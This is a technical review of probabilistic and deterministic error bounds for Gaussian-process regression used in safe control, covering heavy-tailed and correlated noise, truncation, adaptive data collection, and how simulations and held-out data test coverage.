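Averaging heavy-tailed errors brings the far tail close to Gaussian only slowly, because one huge error can still dominate a sum of a hundred. With 100 equal weights, the 99.9% bound fails three times as often as it should.

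The relevant sample size at x is the number of errors that share the weight there, which can be far smaller than the size of the data set. With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, an isolated measurement has a weight of 0.99 at its own input. If the data lie three length scales apart, the kernel correlation between neighbours is 0.01, so the prediction at each data input depends almost entirely on one measurement, even if the data set contains thousands.

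Averaging also does not reduce a disturbance that acts on the machine itself, such as a gust of wind. The real next state is then f(x) plus a new disturbance, so a certificate for that state must account for the tail of a single disturbance, however well the controller knows f.

### Four classes of noise

Teutsch and colleagues replace the Gaussian assumption with four classes of noise, each wider than the one before: bounded, sub-Gaussian, sub-exponential and variance-bounded. They leave the limited-data part of the error unchanged and derive a separate limit on |h(x)ᵀε| for each class. Here L = ln(2/δ), ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and h_max is the largest absolute weight. For independent errors with mean zero, the limits at a single input are as follows.

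- **Bounded.** No error exceeds m, and the standard deviation is at most s. The limit is the smaller of √(2L) m‖h‖ and √(2L) s‖h‖ + (2/3)L m h_max.
- **Sub-Gaussian with scale R.** The limit is √(2L) R‖h‖.
- **Sub-exponential with parameters ν and a.** These errors satisfy E[exp(tε)] ≤ exp(t²ν²/2), but only for |t| < 1/a, so their tails may fall as slowly as an exponential. The limit is the larger of √(2L) ν‖h‖ and 2L a h_max.
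- **Variance-bounded.** Only the standard deviation s is limited. Chebyshev's inequality gives s‖h‖/√δ.

At δ = 0.001, the multiplier on ‖h‖ is 3.29 for exactly Gaussian errors, 3.90 for sub-Gaussian errors and 31.6 when only the variance is known. Only the last multiplier applies to the Student-t errors, because E[exp(tε)] is infinite for every t other than zero. A multiplier of 7.46 is enough to cover a single Student-t error, which is far below 31.6.

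The larger multipliers are necessary for their classes. An error that equals ±3.90R with a total probability of just under 0.1%, and is otherwise zero, satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition. For the variance-bounded class, even averaging does not reduce the multiplier needed in the worst case. Suppose each of 100 independent errors is ±316 with probability 0.00001 and otherwise zero, which gives it a standard deviation of 1. With probability 0.1%, one of the 100 errors is not zero, and it alone moves the average by 31.6 times the average's standard deviation. Even 10,000 readings with this error distribution would contain no outlier in 90% of cases. For any fixed distribution in the class, the Gaussian multiplier becomes accurate as the sample grows, but no sample size is large enough for every distribution with the same variance.

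The table gives the limits in units of a single error's standard deviation, for weights that add up to 1. The bounded errors have m = 5s. The sub-exponential row uses the constants of a centred chi-squared variable, which is the square of a Gaussian minus the mean of that square.

| What the engineer knows | One error has all the weight | 100 errors share it equally |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly Gaussian | 3.29 | 0.33 |
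| Sub-Gaussian, R = s | 3.90 | 0.39 |
| Bounded, m = 5s | 19.5 | 0.64 |
| Sub-exponential (chi-squared) | 43.0 | 0.55 |
| Variance only | 31.6 | 3.16 |

When many errors share the weight, knowing more than the variance makes the bound five to ten times narrower. But when one error has all the weight, the formula for bounded noise gives 19.5s even though the error cannot exceed 5s, and the formula for sub-exponential noise gives a wider bound than Chebyshev's inequality, which also applies to that noise. All these bounds are valid, so for each x the user can take the smallest, as long as the choice depends on the weights and not on the measured values.

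The guarantee for each class of measurement errors depends on that class's constants. Teutsch and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds if upper limits are used in place of the constants, but a value estimated from a few readings is not an upper limit.

### From one input to all inputs

To make these limits uniform, Teutsch and colleagues give each of M grid points a failure probability of δ/M. Under sub-Gaussian noise, the multiplier then grows only as the square root of ln(2M/δ). With Chebyshev's inequality, it grows from 1/√δ to √(M/δ). For δ = 0.001 and 1,000 grid points, the sub-Gaussian multiplier is 5.4 and the Chebyshev multiplier is 1,000. For a million grid points, they are 6.5 and about 31,600. Requiring the bound to hold at all sample sizes n multiplies the Chebyshev figure by another 1.28n. Teutsch and colleagues therefore suggest using the pointwise version in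 practice and accepting its weaker guarantee.

The growth with M comes from the union bound and is avoidable. The Cauchy–Schwarz step behind the log-determinant formula limits the noise part at every x by (σ(x)/√λ)·Z, where Z² = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε is one random number. For uncorrelated errors with variance s² and inputs fixed in advance, the expected value of Z² is s² times the trace of K(K + λI)⁻¹. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all x at once,

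|h(x)ᵀε| ≤ (s/√λ) σ(x) √(trace/δ).

With k(x, x) = λ = s² = 1 and δ = 0.001, the multiplier on σ(x) is 31.5 for 100 measurements at one input and 224 for 100 measurements at inputs too far apart to be correlated. These multipliers are large, and σ(x) exceeds ‖h(x)‖ away from the data, but the multipliers do not depend on a grid. For sub-Gaussian errors with R = 1, the multipliers in the log-determinant noise term are 4.3 and 9.1 in the same two cases. Knowing only the variance therefore makes the multiplier about 7 times as large in the first case and 25 times as large in the second.

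### Outliers and truncation

The posterior mean minimizes a sum of squared errors plus a penalty on the norm, so an outlier of size A in the i-th reading shifts μ(x) by hᵢ(x)A, which grows without limit as A grows. With λ = 0.01 and a single reading, an outlier of 10 shifts the prediction at that input by 9.9, or 99 posterior standard deviations. With 100 readings at the same input, the same outlier in one of them shifts the prediction by only 0.10, but the posterior standard deviation σ has fallen to 0.01, so the shift is still 10σ.

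One remedy is to cut off extreme readings before fitting. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs*, replace every reading larger than a level b by zero. The readings that remain are bounded, so sub-Gaussian theory applies with a scale proportional to b. The cut also introduces a bias, because it removes real signal along with the outliers. If the mean square of a reading is at most v, the bias per reading is at most v/b. A high level makes the noise term large and a low level makes the bias large. Chowdhury and Gopalan balance the two by letting the level grow as b = √v · n^(1/4), and obtain the multiplier

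B + (3b/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The noise term is 9.5 times larger than in the log-determinant formula with R = √v after 100 measurements, and 30 times larger after 10,000. When the algorithm measures the same input repeatedly, σ falls like 1/√n there, so the width still shrinks, but only like n^(−1/4). However, the bound depends on δ only logarithmically, holds when inputs are chosen using earlier readings, and has a version for errors with infinite variance.

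Truncation requires a moment bound v on the readings, not just on the errors, so v must include the size of f. Chowdhury and Gopalan mention in a footnote that a bound on f can turn a noise moment into the one they need, and Teutsch and colleagues count this bound as additional knowledge. However, a norm bound B on f already implies |f(x)| ≤ B√k(x, x). The confidence bounds do become wider, because the formula treats the size of f as if it were noise. If f reaches 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.014, then √v is about 2, or about 140 times that standard deviation. Subtracting a rough model, fitted to separate data, before truncating would reduce this widening, because only the remainder would count towards v.

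These numbers come from a comparison by Teutsch and colleagues with chi-squared noise, in which they combined truncation with their own grid argument. Their sub-exponential bound gave an uncertainty region less than a tenth the size of the region from this combination and less than a hundredth the size of the region from Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound. The variance-only bound was narrower than Chowdhury and Gopalan's when data were few but grew faster as measurements accumulated. Two details make the comparison less exact.

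- The conversion from noise to readings uses E[y²] ≤ 2f² + 2E[ε²]. For errors with mean zero, E[y²] equals f² + E[ε²], so both truncation bounds are up to √2 wider than necessary in their noise terms.
- The printed value of ν for this noise is 0.2, but the standard calculation gives 0.02. The larger value is valid and makes the sub-exponential bound wider than it has to be.

The comparison also assumes B = 1, although the benchmark function's norm is about 2.4 under the kernel used there. This mismatch affects coverage but not the ranking of the noise terms.

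Chowdhury and Gopalan's second algorithm truncates later in the calculation. It approximates the kernel with finitely many features and truncates the product of reading and weight separately for each feature direction. For a squared-exponential kernel, its regret grows at the slowest possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. This result concerns search speed and does not provide a narrow confidence band for a controller.

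Another remedy is to combine several fits by their median. Teutsch and colleagues mention this alternative but do not analyse it. Here we split the data at random into 56 groups, fit a model to each, and take the median of the 56 predictions at x. By Chebyshev's inequality, the noise part in each group exceeds two of its standard deviations with probability at most 1/4. The noise part of the median can exceed that bound only if at least half of the groups do, which has a probability below 0.1% if the groups are independent. With 5,600 readings at one input, the half-width is 0.20s, compared with 0.42s for the ordinary mean and the variance-only limit. The advantage grows at stricter levels, because the number of groups increases only with ln(1/δ). But each model sees only 1/56 of the data, so the limited-data part becomes much larger. With 100 measurements, most groups would have just two.

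### Correlated errors

Averaging reduces positively correlated errors less than independent ones. If the errors in 100 readings at one input have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.1 between any two, the mean of the readings has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.10 if the errors were independent. A nominal 99.9% interval that assumes independent Gaussian errors then covers the truth only 68% of the time. If the correlation is instead 0.9 between consecutive readings and decays as the time between readings grows, as in a slowly drifting sensor, the coverage is 57%.

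Teutsch and colleagues describe correlation by a matrix C that plays the role of R² for the whole error vector. For independent errors C is R² times the identity matrix, and different values on the diagonal describe noise whose size varies from one input to another. The noise part is then at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)) · √(h(x)ᵀC h(x)).

Any matrix that assigns every weighted sum at least as much variance as C does also gives a valid bound. The engineer therefore needs only an upper limit on the correlations, not their exact values. If nothing is known about the correlations, the standard deviation of h(x)ᵀε can be as large as s times the sum of the absolute weights. For 100 equal weights, this worst-case value is ten times the value for independent errors, and more data do not reduce it.

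The formula can also guide data collection. The large weights in h(x) belong to inputs near x, so the correlation between errors at neighbouring inputs matters most. If the engineer measures the inputs in random order, neighbours are usually far apart in time and a drifting sensor does little harm. A machine that moves slowly along a trajectory measures neighbouring states one after the other, which is the worst order for a drifting sensor. Neither order removes a constant offset, and none of the classes above covers one, because they all assume errors with mean zero.

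### Inputs chosen from earlier readings

The bounds of Teutsch and colleagues require inputs fixed in advance, because if a controller uses a measurement to choose the next input, the weights h(x) depend on the errors they multiply. One of the paper's results allows the distribution of each error to depend on earlier errors, but its proof still uses fixed weights.

Suppose an algorithm searching near a safety threshold measures at one input until the plain 95% interval around the average lies entirely above or below the threshold, or until it has taken 100 readings. If f equals the threshold at that input, the final interval excludes the true value in more than a third of runs, even with Gaussian errors. The bounds of Teutsch and colleagues would correct this problem because they allow for all sample sizes, and only the stopping time depends on the data. They do not cover an algorithm that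 chooses among many inputs, because they allow for every length of one planned sequence but not for every sequence the algorithm might have followed.

The log-determinant noise term already handles sub-Gaussian noise, but its proof does not extend to heavier tails because the gambler's expected gain would be infinite. The Markov argument above still works if each error has mean zero and variance at most s² given everything before it. The expected value of Z² is then at most s² times the expected log-determinant, whatever rule chose the inputs. For a sample size fixed in advance, the largest possible log-determinant replaces the trace, which raises the multiplier for the 100 uncorrelated inputs from 224 to 263.

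A simpler solution is to collect data in batches. The controller uses earlier batches to plan the inputs of the next one, does not change those inputs during the batch, and computes the bound from the last batch alone. The errors in that batch did not affect its inputs, so the narrower bounds apply, but the controller has to discard the older data when computing them.

### Limits that do not use probability

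Deterministic bounds avoid the questions of tails, correlation and input choice altogether. The bound of Lahr and colleagues assumes that f has norm at most B and that the sum of the squared errors, their energy, is at most E². For any positive λ, the error of μ(x) is then at most βσ(x), with

β² = B² + E²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

Here λ is a free parameter, and μ and σ depend on it. Each value of λ gives a valid upper limit on f(x), and the smallest of these limits equals the largest value that any permitted function and errors can produce, so no narrower bound is possible from the same assumptions. The best λ varies with the input and differs between the upper and lower limits. Far from the data, the best λ tends to infinity and the bound becomes B√k(x, x).

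β² is negative if its last term, the norm and energy that the data have used up, exceeds the sum of the other two. In that case, no function and errors within the assumed limits could have produced the data, so B or E must be too small. The formula for σ alone can never show this. A positive β² does not prove that B and E are large enough.

This certainty makes the deterministic bound wider than the Gaussian interval. Consider 100 readings at almost the same input, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1. By the formula used earlier for the whole error vector, their energy stays below 166 with probability 99.9%, so the engineer sets E² = 166. The readings scatter around their own average with an energy of about 99, which leaves 67 for a common shift. A shift of 0.82 in all 100 errors has this energy, so the half-width is 0.82, compared with 0.33 for the Gaussian interval.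 With 10,000 readings, the half-widths are 0.23 and 0.033. The deterministic bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4) because it must allow for errors that all shift in the same direction.

If the engineer derives the energy limit from a limit m on each error, as E² = nm², the bound may not shrink at all with more readings. For errors with standard deviation m/5, the half-width at a repeatedly measured input stays near 0.98m. Applying the limit m to each error directly gives a tighter bound, because f must then lie within m of every reading. Its width depends on how close the errors come to the limit. After 100 readings with errors spread uniformly between −m and m, the half-width is about 0.02m, compared with 0.19m for a 99.9% Gaussian interval. With bell-shaped errors of standard deviation m/5, it is 0.50m, compared with 0.066m for the Gaussian interval. If the engineer sets m just 2% too low,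 the interval for uniform errors is typically empty.

Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, extend the exact solution to individual limits, and to functions with several outputs. They describe the errors by any number of ellipsoids that must all contain the error vector. A limit on each error and a limit on the energy are both special cases. Each ellipsoid has its own noise parameter in place of the single λ, and the sum

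B² + Σⱼ Eⱼ²/λⱼ − (norm and energy used by the data)

replaces the expression for β². Every choice of the parameters is valid, so a controller can stop optimizing them at any moment and still have a correct bound. Every stationary point is also a global optimum, which suits gradient methods. Earlier closed-form bounds correspond to fixed parameter values. With λ = m² for all of them, the middle term equals n, the number of measurements, and this explains why those bounds are wide.

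The example is a two-dimensional model of a quadrotor whose unknown acceleration depends on its tilt. The wind is stronger parallel to the ground, so an ellipse describes the possible disturbances. On the paper's scale of suboptimality, with 100 measurements, replacing the ellipses with separate limits on each component made the bound worse by 0.22 on average, and a closed-form bound was worse by 0.70. A standard convex solver took 0.66 seconds on average to find the exact solution. With 1,000 measurements it took about five minutes, far too long for a controller that needs many bounds per second.

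The 2025 bound requires distinct inputs because it treats the noise as a function of the input. The 2026 version removes this restriction by treating the errors as a list of numbers, so measurements can be repeated at the same input. Another advantage, according to Lahr and colleagues, is that the bound stays valid for any subset of the data, even one selected after seeing the readings, and such a selection is often necessary with large data sets.

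### Bounded errors with mean zero

An engineer who knows that no error exceeds m often also has reason to believe that the errors are independent and have mean zero. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, use both kinds of knowledge. Their bound is

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(B² − c) + √(2 ln(2/δ)) m‖h(x)‖.

The number c is the smallest value of FᵀK_λ⁻¹F over all function values F within m of the readings, where K_λ = K + λI. It is the part of the norm that f must have to be consistent with the data. Solving a quadratic program gives c. The noise term equals the first limit given above for bounded errors. Reed and colleagues also give a deterministic version, in which m times the sum of the absolute weights replaces the noise term.

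The deterministic bound can be narrower than the probabilistic one. For N equal weights that sum to 1, the deterministic noise term is m, while the probabilistic term at δ = 0.001 is 3.90m/√N. The deterministic bound, which holds with certainty, is therefore narrower for up to 15 readings. With 100 readings, the probabilistic term is 0.39m.

Reed and colleagues tested their bounds on a linear system with two inputs and errors of at most 0.1. At δ = 0.05, the average width was 0.57 for their probabilistic bound and 0.86 for their deterministic one, compared with 1.45 for an earlier deterministic bound and 5.72 for the log-determinant formula. The true error of the model was about 0.06. They conclude that their probabilistic bounds are at least ten times narrower than earlier ones. Part of this advantage comes from evaluating the log-determinant formula with a noise variance slightly above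 1, although the formula allows any positive value and the real errors never exceed 0.1. The formula also holds for all inputs jointly, whereas the new probabilistic bound holds for each input separately. A corollary presented as a uniform bound takes the largest half-width over a region, but it too holds only for each x separately. The barrier certificates built on this corollary need a bound that holds jointly, and of the paper's bounds only the deterministic one does.

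They also write that the bound extends to data gathered online if the noise remains independent of the past. That condition is not sufficient for the probabilistic bound. In the threshold example, the errors were independent of everything before them, but the interval still failed because the later choices depended on the errors.

### Noise limits from sampled scenarios

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, ask for a different kind of knowledge. Their method needs no constants such as R or m, but it needs a computer program that can draw from the noise distribution, which may be heavy-tailed and may vary with the input. For each measurement, the algorithm draws many artificial errors and uses the largest as a limit for the real one. With one unknown function, a failure probability of 0.1% per error and a confidence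 of 99.9%, it draws about 7,400 errors for the first measurement and 16,600 for the hundredth. The multiplier is then

B + √(q/λ) · (root of the sum of the squared limits),

where q, the largest eigenvalue of K(K + λI)⁻¹, is below 1.

The bound is wide because the formula treats every error as if it were as large as the largest of thousands. With λ = 1 and 100 Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1 at a single input, the noise term is about 40, compared with 4.3 from the log-determinant formula. For the Student-t errors, the noise term is roughly 300. The Markov argument gives at most 68 for those errors and uses only their variance, but it covers only one sample size.

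The theorem guarantees the limit on each error separately, so all 100 limits are only guaranteed to hold together with 90% probability, but the resulting interval is still stated at the original 99.9%. The limits are so large that this may rarely matter in practice. For sub-Gaussian noise, Tokmak and colleagues recommend drawing from a Gaussian with standard deviation R because they incorrectly take it to have the heaviest tails the condition allows. An error that equals ±4R with a total probability of 0.06% and is otherwise zero also satisfies the condition, and it reaches 4R in magnitude about ten times as often as the Gaussian.

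## Simulation: counting how often the bounds fail when the truth is known

In a simulation, the programmer chooses f and can therefore check whether a band contains it. The procedure follows the definition of coverage for a fixed function.

1. Generate a function f with a known RKHS norm.
2. Draw the inputs, evaluate f there and add random errors.
3. Fit the Gaussian process and compute the band μ ± βσ.
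4. Record a violation if f lies outside the band at any point of a fine grid.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times with the same f, and compare the share of violations with δ. Then start again with another function.

In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier experiment of this kind. Previous work had tested only the final algorithms, or had used functions that did not come from a known RKHS.

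### The right kernel

Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 functions of norm 2 on the interval from −1 to 1. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 random inputs, with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.5, and checked the band at 1,000 grid points. The grid spacing was about 1% of the shortest length scale, so a violation was very unlikely to fall between grid points. With the correct kernel, they found no violations in any data set, whether the kernel was squared-exponential with length scale 0.2 or Matérn with ν = 3/2. The table gives the average multipliers.

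| δ | Squared-exponential | Matérn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.20 | 4.33 |
| 0.01 | 4.45 | 4.57 |
| 0.001 | 4.67 | 4.78 |
| 0.0001 | 4.88 | 4.98 |

These multipliers come from the misprinted formula that lacks the factor 1/√λ. Solving that formula for the log-determinant (subtracting B = 2 from each squared-exponential value, dividing by R = 0.5, squaring, and subtracting 2 ln(1/δ)) gives about 14.8 in all four rows, which is close to what 50 inputs produce under a kernel with amplitude 1. The correct formula, with the λ = 0.5 used in the experiment, would give multipliers of about 5.5 to 6.4. The bands therefore passed the test although they were narrower than the theorem requires.

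The bounds should rarely fail in this experiment because the band is much wider than the likely error. Away from the ends of the interval, σ is about 0.28, so the half-width at δ = 0.1 is about 1.17. The limited-data part of the error is at most 0.24 for any function of norm 2, and the noise part has a standard deviation of about 0.18. For f to leave the band, the noise part must exceed 0.93, which is more than five of its standard deviations. This should happen in only about five data sets per million. The margin is large partly because λ was twice the real noise variance of 0.25, which made σ larger, and partly because the theorem covers all sample sizes, while the experiment checked only n = 50.

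The bands added only a little information to the norm bound. With amplitude 1, that bound alone keeps f between −2 and 2. The tested bands had half-widths of about 1.2 to 1.4, and the correct multipliers would raise these to about 1.5 to 1.8.

### A length scale that is too long

Fiedler and colleagues then generated functions with a length scale of 0.2 and fitted them with a length scale of 0.5. The wrong kernel narrows the band because it lowers σ from about 0.28 to 0.19 and also reduces the multiplier by making the log-determinant smaller. In the table, a function counts as failing if its share of violations exceeds δ.

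| δ | Multiplier | Violations allowed per 10,000 data sets | Failing functions, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4.16 | 100 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 4.41 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 4.64 | 1 | 13 |

The number of failing functions rises as δ falls because the multiplier grows by only 20% while the allowed number of violations drops by a factor of 1,000. The last row is weak evidence by itself, because two violations are enough to count as a failure and a function with a failure probability of exactly 0.0001 would reach two in 26% of experiments. The paper does not report how far each function exceeded its limit.

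One can calculate how bad the mismatch could be without drawing any functions. For fixed inputs, the function with the largest limited-data error at a point x is a multiple of

k̃(·, x) − Σᵢ hᵢ(x) k̃(·, xᵢ),

where k̃ is the true kernel and the weights h(x) come from the wrong one. With 50 evenly spaced inputs and a norm of 2, this error is about 0.9 in the middle of the interval, whereas the half-width at δ = 0.1 is only about 0.73. This function would leave the band in most data sets. The random functions in the experiment were mostly much easier.

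The robust theorem removed all violations, but its bands averaged about 95 to 97 in width, about 24 times the trivial range 2B√k(x, x) = 4. If the reported width is a half-width, as the paper's description of a tube around μ suggests, the bands were about 48 times as wide as that range. The trivial range also has full coverage, so we learn nothing useful about the theorem from its restored coverage.

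### How the choice of test functions hides failures

The failures in the table came from functions built with an orthonormal basis of the RKHS. When Fiedler and colleagues repeated the experiment with random sums of kernel functions, also of norm 2, they found no violations. Someone who used only the second method, the standard one, would have concluded that the wrong length scale did no harm.

The two methods generate functions of different smoothness. The kernel sums had between 5 and 200 terms, with centres spread at random over the interval and independent Gaussian coefficients. If there are many centres c, the covariance between f(x) and f(x′) is roughly proportional to the integral of k(x, c)k(x′, c) over c. For a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 0.2, this integral is a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 0.2√2 ≈ 0.28, so the kernel sums vary more slowly than draws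 from the prior with the true length scale. The functions eₙ of an orthonormal basis satisfy Σₙ eₙ(x)eₙ(x′) = k(x, x′), so sums of them with independent coefficients behave like draws with length scale 0.2. This fits the observation by Fiedler and colleagues that the basis functions led to sharper turns.

However, the hardest function above is also a weighted sum of kernel functions. Such sums can therefore cause the failure, but sums with random coefficients are very unlikely to do so.

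The orthonormal basis also introduces a bias. Its n-th function is proportional to xⁿ exp(−x²/(2·0.2²)) and peaks at ±0.2√n. Nearly half of the 50 functions used (n from 0 to 49) peak outside the interval from −1 to 1. A test function can therefore have much of its norm outside the region covered by the data and the grid, and that part of the norm hardly tests the bound.

If one function produces no violations in 10,000 data sets, its failure probability is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. This supports the bounds with δ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for that function, but cannot confirm δ = 0.0001. If none of 50 functions fails, up to 6% of the functions from the same generator could still fail, also with 95% confidence. Neither number applies to functions that the generator rarely or never produces. Because the theorem covers all functions with norm at most B, simulation cannot prove it, though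 one clear failure would refute it.

For example, when Fiedler and colleagues tested the opposite mismatch, generating functions with a length scale of 0.5 and fitting them with 0.2, they again found no violations, as their proposition about underestimated length scales predicts. The proposition is false in general, as the ten-dimensional example given earlier shows. But in one dimension the growth of the norm adds at most 0.14 to the limited-data error, and a half-width of 1.17 is easily large enough to cover that.

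### A constant multiplier of 2

Many controllers use a multiplier set by hand, so Fiedler and colleagues also tested 20 multipliers ranging from 2 up to the theoretical value at δ = 0.01. With the Matérn kernel, even a multiplier of 2 gave no violations. With the squared-exponential kernel and multipliers near 2, the bounds failed far more often than 1% of the time for the worst functions, especially those generated from the orthonormal basis. Whether a multiplier looks safe can therefore depend on the kernel and on how the test functions are generated.

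In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues tested a multiplier of 2 on harder functions. They used the orthonormal basis to generate 100 functions of norm 10, with a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 0.2/√2 (about 0.14). For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 inputs, with Gaussian errors of variance 0.01, and fitted a model with the correct length scale to each. On average, 2,727 of the 10,000 bands did not fully contain the function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. When a safe search algorithm used such bands on one function, a similar share of runs included unsafe measurements.

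The standard deviation is more informative than the average. For counts between 0 and 10,000 with an average of 2,727, the largest possible standard deviation is 4,453, which occurs when the bounds for each function fail on either all of its data sets or none. The observed value is 87% of this maximum. For most functions, the bounds must therefore have failed on either a small or a very large share of the data sets, so the average failure rate of 27% does not describe the risk for a typical function. An engineer with one machine is dealing with one such function and does not know whether its bounds fail rarely or often.

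The printed design suggests a reason for this split. The inputs came from the interval from 0 to 1, but the check covered −2 to 2, so three quarters of the checked interval contained no data. More than a few length scales from the data, μ is nearly 0 and σ is nearly 1 (for a kernel with amplitude 1), so the band runs from about −2 to 2. A function of norm 10 can reach 10. If it leaves this range anywhere in the unmeasured region, the band misses it in practically every data set, whatever the noise. Otherwise, that region causes no violations.

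Extrapolation may account for most of the result, because noise seems to have contributed little. If λ equalled the real noise variance of 0.01, the noise part of the error would exceed 2σ somewhere between 0 and 1 in almost half of all data sets. A fixed bias from limited data cannot reduce this share, so the bounds should have failed nearly 5,000 times for every function, far above the reported average. A larger λ would explain the lower count. In the 2021 experiment, λ was 0.5, equal to the noise standard deviation. The same choice in 2024 would give λ = 0.1, and noise would then almost never push the error past 2σ. Most violations would have to come from limited data, which is scarcest outside the measured interval.

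A multiplier of 2 is also too small inside the measured interval. For the hardest function of norm 10, the limited-data error there is about 2.5σ with λ = 0.01 and about 3σ with λ = 0.1. Far from the data, a valid multiplier must be at least 10 because f can reach 10. The log-determinant formula gives a multiplier of about 18 with R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The experiment shows that a constant of 2 is unsafe for such functions, but 27% is not an estimate of how often it fails where the data are dense.

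### Heavy-tailed errors and fitted parameters

All these experiments used Gaussian errors and fixed kernel parameters. Teutsch and colleagues simulated bounded and chi-squared errors, but compared the bounds by their width and by how often a controller remained feasible. Their 100 runs per setting would in any case be too few to test the bounds by counting violations at their δ of 0.001, because a bound that failed at ten times that rate would still show no violation in 37% of such experiments.

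The 2021 design gives an idea of how often the bounds would fail with heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the errors kept their standard deviation of 0.5 but followed a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Each measurement has a weight of about 0.15 at its own input, so a single error of 15 to 18 standard deviations, depending on the multiplier, is enough to push μ out of the band there. Gaussian errors are never that large in practice. With Student-t errors, at least one of the 50 measurements has an error that large in about 0.6% of data sets at the smallest of the four multipliers and 0.4% at the largest.

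| Nominal failure probability δ | Approximate share of data sets with a violation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

The bound would pass at δ = 0.1 and 0.01 but fail about four times as often as allowed at 0.001 and about forty times as often at 0.0001. Raising the multiplier from 4.20 to 4.88 barely lowers the failure rate because the tail of the error distribution falls so slowly. A simulation meant to support a certificate at a small δ therefore has to test that same δ, with enough data sets to observe rare violations.

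If the model's parameters are fitted, the program must fit them again for every simulated data set, so that the count includes failures caused by errors in the fit. Capone and colleagues explain that fitting is risky with few data because the marginal likelihood can be nearly flat around its maximum. Short and long length scales then fit the data about equally well, and the maximum may lie at a length scale that is too long.

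Coverage can depend strongly on the kernel family. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) compares kernels in a smaller test, on a simulated polynomial system with two state variables and a quadratic unknown part. With the same training and test data, the nominal 95% intervals contained only about 34% of the test points for kernels from the squared-exponential family and 74.5% for a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2. If the errors were roughly Gaussian, they were about 4.5 times as large as the model's standard deviation in the first case and 1.7 times in the second.

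The squared-exponential kernels nevertheless predicted more accurately than the Matérn kernel, so choosing a kernel by prediction error would have led to worse coverage.

These percentages are shares of test points, not coverage over repeated data sets. Errors at neighbouring test points are correlated, so one unlucky fit can put many points outside their intervals, and a second training set could give quite different shares. The result is still a clear failure for a uniform bound.

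## Held-out data: what small samples can show about coverage

On a real machine, f is unknown, so an engineer can't check directly whether the band contains it. The engineer can hold back some of the measurements, fit the model to the rest, and count how many held-out values fall outside their intervals.

### Measurements instead of function values

Held-out values contain noise, so the interval to test is μ(x) ± β√(σ²(x) + λ) instead of the narrower band μ(x) ± βσ(x) that a certificate uses. The noise can hide a large error in the narrower band.

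Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the model's posterior standard deviation σ is 0.05, but its mean μ is off by 0.25 at every test input. The error is five posterior standard deviations, so the 95% bound on f fails everywhere. The 95% interval for a new measurement has a half-width of 0.98 and still contains 92.2% of new measurements. Among 100 test points, about eight measurements should fall outside the interval instead of the expected five, but a correct model also produces eight or more misses 13% of the time. Detecting the shortfall with 80% probability requires about 450 independent test points.

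If the engineer fits the noise variance, the check becomes even weaker. When the error of 0.25 is absorbed into the noise estimate, the fitted noise standard deviation is 0.56 and the intervals contain 95.2% of new measurements. This is almost exactly the nominal 95%, although the bound on f still fails at every input.

Repeated measurements at one test input can reveal the error. The average of 100 repeats has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a discrepancy of 0.25 is easy to detect, but each check requires 100 measurements. Averaging doesn't reveal a constant sensor offset, because the offset shifts the training and test data equally.

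### Counting rare failures

If a bound fails 3% of the time, it has just under a 5% chance of holding in all of 100 independent tests. Seeing no failures in 100 tests is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3%. In general, this limit is close to 3 divided by the number of tests, so supporting a failure rate of at most 0.1% takes 2,995 tests without a failure. If the bound fails once, the required number rises to about 4,740.

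Even a good bound can easily miss this standard. A bound with a true failure rate of 0.0005, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. At a true rate of 0.0001, the chance is 74%.

Held-out points from one experiment also test only one fitted model. Each test of a uniform bound's coverage needs its own training data and a check of the whole domain, so 2,995 tests would require 2,995 experiments.

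### Points along one trajectory

Successive states of a machine are close together, and the model's errors at those states are similar. If the results of successive tests have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with the time between them, 1,000 tests estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 53 independent ones. If none of the 1,000 tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 5.5%, instead of the 0.3% it would be if the tests were independent.

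When a trajectory is split at random into training and test points, nearly every test point has a training point right beside it, so the test measures how well the model interpolates between measurements a moment apart. Holding out whole runs avoids this but leaves few tests. If the bound holds throughout ten held-out runs, it could still fail in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, treat each trajectory as one data point and score it by the largest model error anywhere along it. An upper bound on this score also bounds the error at every moment of the trajectory, as a safety proof requires.

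### An estimated noise scale

Small samples also leave the scale of the noise uncertain. Suppose an engineer takes ten measurements at one input and uses their average and sample standard deviation s to compute a 99.9% interval for f at that input. If the errors are Gaussian, the multiplier on the standard error is 3.29 when the noise standard deviation is known, but 4.78, from the Student-t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, when s is used instead.

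| Repeated measurements | Correct 99.9% multiplier | Failure rate if the engineer uses 3.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.61 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 4.78 | 0.9% |
| 30 | 3.66 | 0.26% |
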